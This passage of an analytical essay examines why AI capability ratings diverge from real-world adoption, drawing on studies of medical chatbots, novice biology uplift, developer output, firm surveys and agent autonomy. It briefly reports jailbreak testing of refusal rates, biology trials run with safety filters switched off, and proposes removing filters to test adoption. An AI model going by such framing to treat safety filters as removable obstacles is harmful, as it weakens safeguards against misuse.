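Developers can at least run the code an AI gives them, but most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no way to check the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people assess medical scenarios with the help of large language models (LLMs). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+,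 or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The conversations show two points at which the right answer was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
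|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss came largely from people leaving out important information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the person supplied more later in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

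The second loss came from how people used the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The break-even rule assumes that users catch every error, but these users caught few.

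The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without a chatbot as for those with one. The groups didn't differ significantly in deciding what to do. The trial had no real patients, and someone in actual pain might describe it more fully than someone reading from a script.

Tests without human participants would have missed the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the results were better than the real participants' results and only weakly related to them.

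All three models date from 2024. A current model may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but people could still choose badly among its suggestions. Only a new trial would show how much of the gap remains. The gap can remain even when the users are experts. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists in either case.

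### Novices in a laboratory

Language models also outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

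The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed them. With only nine successes in total, the result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

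After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 (well over a doubling). Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, which is progress that a pass-or-fail measure misses.

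Participants had trouble getting good help from the models, which often produced wrong genetic sequences. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

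The trial used the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, adding GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, all with safety filters switched off. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skills are all changing. For the same reason, the upper limit of 2.62 shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

### From activity to output

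Even when people finish individual tasks faster, their employer may not get much more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They counted output at successive stages, from lines of code to commits (recorded bundles of related changes), pull requests, projects and releases (the packaged versions that users install). The study was observational. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

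| What they counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only 30%, so the gain for the same developers is six times larger when measured in commits than in releases.

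Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with human bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort such as reviewing and coordinating, which AI has sped up less. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people put in the same effort as before at the next, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

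Here *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%, and *σ* measures how easily more input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, a low value that makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The gain shrinks again at every later stage, so in this model an improvement of a given size raises final output more the closer it is to the finished product.

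He and colleagues studied one bottleneck, code review. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase that includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When the researchers compared each developer's record before and after adopting AI, and removed monthly changes shared by all developers, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase. A stricter method gave an average effect of about 14%, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero, although they argue that this method understates gains that grow with use.

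Pull requests were the official target, but developers do not seem to have increased their count by splitting work into smaller ones. The researchers found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers had no measure of what the additional code was worth.

Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. In the break-even rule, the company reduced *R* partly by having people check less. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so any increase in errors hasn't shown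 up yet, but this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer, but they didn't need more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. In both studies, AI-written code took up more of reviewers' attention, but the results differ on whether it needed more rounds of review.

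The period covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on spending. Its bill for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That is consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

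Demirer and colleagues tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps never attracted even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which may be where much of the benefit lies. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026. Demirer and colleagues think that whether releases catch up with commits will depend on whether newer tools write code that needs less review or take over some of the later stages.

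## Measuring adoption and finding what holds it back

A tool that saves people time in a trial may still go unused once the trial ends. To find out, a rater has to measure adoption, and the result depends heavily on what she counts. For example, the firm with the reconciliation system could report that 3% of its bookkeepers use it in a given week, or only that the firm uses AI.

### Counting firms

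The best-known American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, for which the Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses. Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked each business whether it had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed the wording to "any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose office staff wrote advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the new wording raised the measured share of businesses using AI from about 10% to 17%.

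The old wording had misled researchers. Only 5% to 7% of firms said they used AI, and several early papers concluded that firms were adopting it slowly, but in surveys of workers, 35% to 40% said they used it on the job. In Europe, where firms choose from a list of eight AI technologies, the share using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production. Applying that ratio to the United States, the St. Louis Fed economists estimated that 34% of American firms were using AI in early 2025. Only half as many reported using it in response to the new question, perhaps because firms recall more uses when they see a list of specific technologies.

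*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra set of questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and early 2026. TechInformed reports that a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis puts the share of firms using AI at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026.

| What the Census figures count | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, October 2025 | About 10% |
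| Firms using AI in any business function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI for work tasks, same period | 23% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 41% |
| Firms using AI in any business function, April to June 2026 | Just over 21% |

Weighting by employees gives large firms more influence, but it counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including those who don't use it themselves. The firm with 200 bookkeepers would add all 200 to the weighted figure, although only six use the system. Surveys of individuals avoid this problem. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. The match with the 41% in the table is a coincidence.

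Counting firms also hides how little many of them do with AI. Among the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. A firm that used AI to draft one advertisement in the past two weeks counts the same as one that runs all its customer service on AI. Only about 10% of the businesses answered the extra questions, so the figures could be skewed if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

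### Counting tasks

Anthropic tried to measure how much of each occupation's work AI does in a March 2026 study. The study starts from scores that other researchers gave in 2023 to each task in the O*NET database of occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. These scores imply that AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. The study then uses records of what people do with Claude to calculate "observed exposure", which is 33% for computer and mathematical occupations.

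The two percentages count tasks differently, so comparing them doesn't show that people use about a third of what AI can do. Observed exposure gives full weight to tasks that Claude does automatically and half weight to tasks that a person does with its help. Suppose an occupation has ten equally long tasks, nine of which score 1 in theory, and workers use Claude for six of those nine, always working alongside it. Theoretical exposure is 90%. Observed exposure is 6 × 0.5 = 3 tasks out of ten, or 30%, even though workers use Claude for two-thirds of the tasks it could speed up.

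Other features of the method also affect the gap. The records cover only Claude, so a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day adds nothing to observed exposure. The theoretical scores are judgements about speed, made for the models of early 2023, and aren't based on tests of whether a model does the task reliably. They could be too low for the models of 2026 on some tasks and too high on others. Authorising drug refills, an example Anthropic gives, has the top theoretical score but never appeared in its data. A language model could plausibly speed up that task, but the law, a pharmacy's software or the need for a person to check the result could each prevent pharmacies from using one.

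### Comparing heavy users with typical ones

OpenAI made the capability overhang a public theme in January 2026 and defined it in two ways within days. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it, while *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and how typical users use it. Someone who starts asking for long, elaborate answers when short ones would do narrows the second gap but not the first, because they get no more value from the longer answers.

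The report's main evidence is a comparison of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. The user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Per message, the ratio was almost three, so heavy users apparently also sent more messages. OpenAI's own employees used, on average, 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber.

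The ratio compares users with one another, so it doesn't measure how far anyone's use falls short of what the system could do for them. OpenAI concedes that it is an "imperfect proxy" for that reason. A median user who wants recipes and help with emails may already be getting nearly everything she needs. Tokens also measure how much reasoning the model does, and a model can reason at length and still be wrong. If OpenAI released a model that reached the same answers with half the reasoning, measured depth of use would fall by half, even though users would be no worse off.

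OpenAI also reports that 19% of active users of its plan for large organisations had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that some of these people may have no data to analyse. OpenAI links deeper use to benefits by citing a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But trials have shown that people misjudge such savings, and people whose work is better suited to AI would probably both use more features and save more time.

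OpenAI earns more when people use its products more, and it uses the same report to advertise its government partnership programme. The idea of an overhang also benefits vendors because it suggests that customers should change their habits, when the product may need to change instead. heise online similarly complains that OpenAI doesn't acknowledge that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. But vendors hold usage records that nobody else has, and their financial interest doesn't make the claim false. A fair test would randomly give some median users training in the advanced features and measure whether their work improved.

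### Measuring the autonomy people grant

A rater can also measure how much users let agents do without supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code, its programming agent. Half of the agent's turns (the stretches of work between starting and stopping) last less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns are more informative about ambitious use. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

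By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People who have used it fewer than 50 times turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it about 750 times do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are unlikely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

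Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main argument is that the longest turns grew steadily, whereas better models alone would have caused a jump at each release. But Anthropic also improves the product daily, and its users and their projects were changing, so the steady rise could have several causes. Turn length is also an imperfect measure, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

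Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, and reports alongside it that the 99.9th-percentile turn lasts about 42 minutes. It warns against comparing the two figures directly, partly because the time horizon measures how long tasks take humans.

People who build agents for others give a different account. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, but bases its main results on the 86 who had a system in use or in a pilot, and on 20 detailed case studies. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, while 17% chose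 compliance and 3% chose governance.

In one case study, for example, the agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It must check the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks, in that order. In another, the agent investigates faults in live software but can only write reports, which engineers then act on. Such low autonomy doesn't necessarily mean low adoption. About a quarter of the surveyed systems served between tens of thousands and more than a million people a day.

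The two studies mostly describe people in different positions. A programmer using Claude Code watches her own project and can usually undo a mistake, while a company that gives an agent to its customers is responsible for errors it may not see. The programmer could reasonably allow more autonomy than the company does, even with the same model.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events for people who build agents. They studied systems that had reached users, so the sample excludes projects that teams abandoned as too unreliable. They collected their data between April and November 2025, so only a repeat of the survey could show whether builders have relaxed the limits for the stronger models of late 2026.

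### Possible causes and how to test them

Low adoption has at least seven possible causes, and several can affect the same office. For each cause, a firm can check its records for signs of it, then change one thing while keeping the model the same.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would reveal it | Single change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | People try the system, find errors and stop | An expert corrects the output before users see it |
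| Missing context or integration | Failures cluster where the system lacked a document or a login | A clerk supplies the missing files and access |
| User skill | Some users get far better results than others on similar tasks | A random group gets training |
| Price | People save the system for valuable tasks, or stop when an allowance runs out | A random group gets free use |
| Law and liability | Lawyers forbid the use, or staff avoid it only where an error could lead to a claim | The vendor accepts liability in writing |
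| Refusals built in for safety | Logs show the system declining legitimate requests | Approved users get access without the filters |
| Slow organisational change | People like the system, but procedures and targets assume that nobody has it | One team may redesign its work around the system |

To test whether unreliable output limits adoption, an expert can correct the existing model's output before users see it. Users then get the same product with fewer errors. If a better model were installed instead, a rise in use wouldn't show whether reliability was the reason, because the new model may also be faster or easier to instruct. Paying the expert may cost more than the system saves, but that is acceptable for a short experiment.

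Some of the other tests have limits too. A vendor's promise to pay for mistakes won't help where the law requires a licensed person to do the work, so a firm would have to compare places with different laws instead. Engineers can switch off a filter outside the model, but removing refusals the model learned in training requires changing the model. Free use tests only the effect of the software's price. A firm will still have to pay to connect the software to old systems, which may cost much more.

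Existing studies provide some evidence on several of these causes. When people interrupt Claude Code, they most often do so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). When the agent stops by itself, 12% of the time it is asking for a missing password or other access. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that fitting an agent into older systems, with their security and compliance rules, had limited what it could do or where they could use it. Price seems to matter less when the alternative is expensive labour. Teams whose agents assist doctors or senior engineers called running costs negligible, though one with a very large volume of work trained its own model to save money. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports a study of euro-area businesses that found wide use but little deep integration,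 with financing among the constraints.

Sometimes the same failure can be attributed to either of two causes. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models as customer-service agents for a fictional computer shop. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Several models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as odd and searched by product name instead. The shop could prevent this failure by tidying its database or by using a model that recovers from empty searches. Raters could therefore call it an integration problem or a model problem and point to a successful repair either way, so they should say which repair they tested.

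### Separating two causes in one office

The reconciliation firm wants to know why only 3% of its bookkeepers use the system, and it suspects unreliable output and missing documents. Its earlier test on a random sample of accounts showed that completing every folder first raises the success rate from 60% to about 75%. Missing documents therefore explain about 15 of the 40 failures in every 100 accounts, and the other 25 or so occur even with complete folders.

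This doesn't show which problem keeps the bookkeepers from using the system. To find out, the firm randomly divides the 200 bookkeepers into four groups of 50. For three months, a clerk completes the folders for the first group, an expert corrects the system's output for the second, the third gets both kinds of help, and the fourth gets neither. In the last week, the firm counts how many people in each group use the system.

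| | Folders as they arrive | Complete folders |
|---|---|---|
| Output as the system produces it | 2 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Output corrected by an expert | 14 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Correcting the output adds 12 users when folders are incomplete and 24 when they are complete, an average of 18. Completing the folders adds 4 users with uncorrected output and 16 with corrected output, an average of 10. Unreliable output is therefore the larger obstacle in this office, but missing documents also limit adoption.

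The combination adds 28 users, far more than the 16 expected from adding the separate effects of 4 and 12. The likely reason is that complete folders save a bookkeeper from collecting files, but she won't bother with a system that still gets one account in four wrong. If the firm had tested only the folders, it would have seen users rise from 2 to 6, which could easily be chance, and might have ruled out missing documents as a cause. Testing one change at a time can therefore miss a cause whose effect depends on another.

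Twenty of the 50 people who got both kinds of help still don't use the system. They may need training, or their managers may still expect the work to follow the old procedure. The firm would need further tests to find out. It should also keep the groups in separate offices if it can, since bookkeepers who hear that the system has improved may try it whichever group they are in.

### Slow diffusion or faulty systems

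Nobody has run an experiment like this on a whole economy, and people disagree about which cause matters most at that scale. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations, laws and habits change much more slowly than models do. On this view, we should expect low use today even if the technology works.

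The electric motor is a common precedent. The economist Paul David told its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Owners had built their factories around a steam engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts, and replacing the engine with one large motor gained them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work, which often required a new building.

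Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, makes a similar case in the company's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*. He says models can already do more than people use them for, and that scaling them up won't by itself solve problems with old systems, governance and organisational change. Microsoft sells AI, so like OpenAI it has an interest in people believing its models are already good enough.

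The rival explanation is that people use AI systems sparingly because the systems have faults that tests don't reveal. A factory owner in 1900 could rely on an electric motor to turn a shaft all day. The analogy with AI holds only if AI systems are comparably reliable, which the two sides dispute. Ritchie and colleagues found that even the best model they tested, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 tasks in the computer shop, so they interpret the ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found as a sign of real limits in capability. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the test environment, and they tested models from December 2025 and earlier.

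People with access to the same models use them to different degrees, which is evidence for slow diffusion. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% use AI, compared with 18% of all firms, though any firm can subscribe to the same products. People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience, which supports the same explanation. But differences in the work could also explain part of both patterns, because a bank has more text for a language model to work on than a bakery does, and people who keep using an agent probably have work that suits it.

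The strongest evidence that faults in AI systems hold back adoption is that builders who know their systems well restrict them and give reliability as the reason. These builders already use AI, so slow learning or unwillingness to try it doesn't explain the restrictions. Research on finished work supports their concern, including METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that had passed automatic tests.

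Other evidence fits both explanations. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API. Programmers may have adopted agents first because they like new tools and already work entirely on computers. They also have automatic tests that catch many of an agent's mistakes, so those mistakes do less harm than they would in a lawyer's work.

*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between benchmark scores and signs of adoption across 50 agents, but this is weak evidence because much of the data was missing. Many of the agents had no published benchmark scores and were given a neutral value. Products without public code or download counts got zero for the adoption signs they don't expose, and OpenAI's Codex scored zero overall, regardless of how many customers it had. Among the 35 agents with public code,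 a combination of benchmark scores and online opinion did predict popularity on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.52.

Tracking use of an unchanged model could help distinguish these explanations. If slow diffusion is the main cause, use should keep rising for years as people learn and firms reorganise. If faults are the main cause, use should level off once people have found the tasks the model does well, then rise when a more reliable model arrives. Some firms could already check this from their own records. Pan and colleagues describe a team that keeps older models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break a working agent.

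The two explanations can also be true of different users. A firm that has never tried AI can't have learned its faults from experience, so cost, habit, hearsay and a lack of suitable work better explain why roughly four in five American firms don't report using it. For agents that carry out long tasks for customers, the 2025 evidence suggests that unreliability is the main limit. Kapoor's work includes both explanations, since he also co-wrote the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that agents' reliability had improved far less than their accuracy.

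## Deciding whether the gap should change the rating

A rater who knows why people don't use a system must still decide whether that should change its rating. She has four options, each of which goes wrong in some cases: keep the rating based on test results, lower it, publish separate ratings for capability and readiness, or choose the measure that suits the decision at hand.

### Keeping the level

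A capability rating should not fall because a law restricts how a model is used. If a parliament banned AI systems from reviewing contracts, the model itself would not change, and a tester would get the same score as before. If the ban lowered the rating and its repeal restored it, a chart of ratings over the years would show AI getting worse and then recovering when only the law had changed.

Ratings that depend on use also arrive late. This is a problem for dangerous abilities, because wide use is the harm that the rating should warn about. In capture-the-flag exercises, for example, players break into a computer to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A rater who waited for criminals to adopt these models could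 not have warned defenders during those three months. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

But a rater who leaves the level unchanged may be ignoring evidence. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a contract-review system works as well as its tests suggest. If it does, she expects 30% of the law firms that try it to keep it, because many will have other reasons to stop. If it doesn't, she expects 5% to keep it. Ten firms try it and all give it up. The chance of that is about 3% if the system works (0.7^10) and 60% if it doesn't (0.95^10), so her confidence should fall from 80% to 16%. Low use is evidence about a system only if people were free to use it and knew enough to judge it. If a new law had forced all ten firms to stop, they would have stopped whether or not the system worked, and her confidence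 should stay at 80%.

### Lowering the level

The case for lowering the rating is that real use exposes failures that tests miss. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed automatic tests, so it would be odd to leave a rating based on those tests unchanged. Saying that someone can do something also usually implies that they can do it reliably, and few people would say that someone who crashes on three of every ten trips can drive.

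The OECD's scales require consistent and reliable performance. Even Morris and colleagues, who ignore deployment, consider reliability when they respond to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but isn't reliably correct, doesn't yet perform well enough. Counting reliability would also give companies more reason to fix faults, because a good demonstration wouldn't permanently settle the rating.

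Low use has causes other than faults, and no formula converts 5% adoption into a number of levels to subtract. A lower rating could also mislead people who worry about misuse, since a criminal who needs one working attack can discard the failed attempts. The defensible version of this position lowers the rating only for failures that testers observe under working conditions, and only by the amount they measure. It uses adoption figures only as a hint about where to look for failures.

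### Giving separate ratings

A rater can avoid choosing by publishing two grades. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has staff describe a model's capabilities in one report and its safeguards in another. In September 2026 OpenAI could therefore announce both that Astra had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of hacking ability, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. With a single grade, OpenAI would have had to leave out one of these findings.

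Separate grades lose no information, and either can change without the other, but readers may repeat only the more impressive one. Even a company's own chief executive can leave out a caveat, as happened at OpenAI in February 2026. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that its new coding model had reached High, and was treating it as High because it couldn't rule this out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

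Some headlines do keep the qualifier, such as "potential" in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026). A rater can make this more likely by putting both grades in one phrase, such as "Competent in tests, ready for typed contracts only", so that anyone quoting only one grade has to deliberately cut the other.

### Rating by purpose

The remaining option is to choose the measure based on the decision it will inform. People guarding against misuse would use best elicited performance, buyers would use reliability, and economists would use adoption. This makes sense because errors matter more in some decisions than in others. Underrating a dangerous system could be a catastrophe, while underrating an office tool wastes a bit of some buyers' time.

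Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much can depend on the measure. He used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance confirmed the claim, but those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and the efficient learning of new skills did not. Under the economic definitions, the claim couldn't be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and a final position ruled out a yes-or-no answer. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement without measuring how widespread it is.

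Pairing each purpose with a single measure is too simple in two cases. An attacker who wants to hit a thousand companies needs a system that works reliably, so assessing that risk requires measuring reliability as well as best performance. Adoption describes this year's economy, but a forecaster also needs to know what the system could do if the present obstacles disappeared.

Companies could also abuse the freedom to choose. A vendor might quote its best elicited score to investors and its single-attempt score to regulators. Aguilera Briones wants an audit of each definition that records who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. A rater can be similarly open by publishing every quantity first, then stating which ones she used for each purpose. Combining separate ratings with rating by purpose in this way seems better than using either alone.

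She still has to decide what belongs in the capability entry.

### Realistic tests of systems that nobody uses

Morris and colleagues want raters to ignore deployment and to demand realistic tasks. These principles are compatible as long as only the tasks have to be realistic. For example, a tester can give last year's contracts, including those with missing pages, to a system that no law firm has bought.

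The conflict starts when a test has to be realistic about users too. That is why Morris and colleagues gave DALL-E 2 two grades, Expert in theory and perhaps only Competent in practice. But a system that nobody has deployed has no users, so the tester would have to guess who they will be, and the grade would depend on whether she guessed professional illustrators or the general public.

Their explanation suggests that they sort obstacles by where the fix would have to happen, although they don't state this as a rule. They attribute the shortfall to a prompting interface that was too complex for most people, which the company can change. The hurdles they want raters to ignore are legal, social, ethical and safety concerns, most of which engineers can't remove by improving the product.

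### A rule for obstacles

Stated explicitly, the rule would be:

*An obstacle counts against a capability if the system must change to remove it. It doesn't count if only the world around the system must change.*

The rule works well in simple cases. If an agent overlooks a clause that makes the client liable for everything, only a better agent will fix that, so the failure counts. If a client's terms forbid AI, the client can sign new terms without any change to the agent, so the ban doesn't count. The rule is harder to apply in other cases, because most of them could be fixed by changing either the agent or the conditions under which it is used.

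| Obstacle | Repair outside the system | Repair to the system |
|---|---|---|
| User skill | Train the users | Make the system ask better questions |
| Missing memory | Staff paste in the earlier correspondence | Build in a store of notes |
| Price | A subsidy, or cheaper chips | A model that needs less computing |
| Harness | The customer builds a better one | The vendor supplies a better one |
| Safety refusals | None, if training produced them | Retrain the model |

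Whether a gap caused by user skill should change the rating depends on whom the claim is about. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public left out important symptoms when they described a medical scenario to a chatbot. If the claim is that the chatbot helps the public, its failure to ask for the missing facts should count against it, because the rater can't assume that the public will supply them unprompted. If the claim is that it helps nurses who already know what to report, this failure matters much less.

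The rater has to decide whether memory and the harness are part of the system being rated. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that also kept its reasoning. Someone rating the model can treat the missing memory as a fault of the test, but someone rating a product that includes the simpler harness has to count it against the product, because customers will get that harness. If a model is given last month's correspondence and still ignores what the client agreed to, the failure counts in both ratings.

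An expensive success is still a success, but the capability claim should include the price. If the claim is "solves 2 of 68 Erdős problems at $300 each," a customer who can spend only $200 knows that it doesn't cover her.

The rule gives the wrong answer on safety refusals. Engineers would have to change the model to remove the refusals it learned in training, so the rule would count them against its capability. But a model that refuses isn't attempting the task, and users may find a way around the refusal. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test using "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Counting refusals against capability would make Astra look worse at hacking than Sol on this test, even though it is much better.

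An amended rule handles these cases better:

*With the task, the users and the budget fixed, an obstacle counts against a capability if the system would have to change for its attempts to succeed.*

Refusals no longer count, because they aren't attempts. User skill and price are no longer ambiguous once the rater has written down the intended users and budget. She also has to write down what the system includes before she sees any results. Otherwise a vendor can define the system as the bare model when the product fails and as the whole product when it succeeds because of its harness.

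The amended rule still has a serious weakness because almost any system will succeed if people simplify the task enough. Robotic arms do well in factories because employers have standardised the objects and the surroundings. If every company wrote its contracts on a form with forty tick boxes, a very simple program could review them, but nobody would conclude that simple programs had always been able to review contracts.

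Raters can settle some of these disputes by asking whether a competent person would also have failed. A clerk would have found the "Vortex Labs" graphics cards despite the database's spelling, so the agents' failure should count. Failures caused by a missing password shouldn't count, because the clerk would have been stopped too. This test works less well for tasks that no person does, such as comparing a million contracts in an afternoon. It also can't be applied to a system that refuses every time, because the rater has no attempts to judge.

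### A gap of degree or of kind

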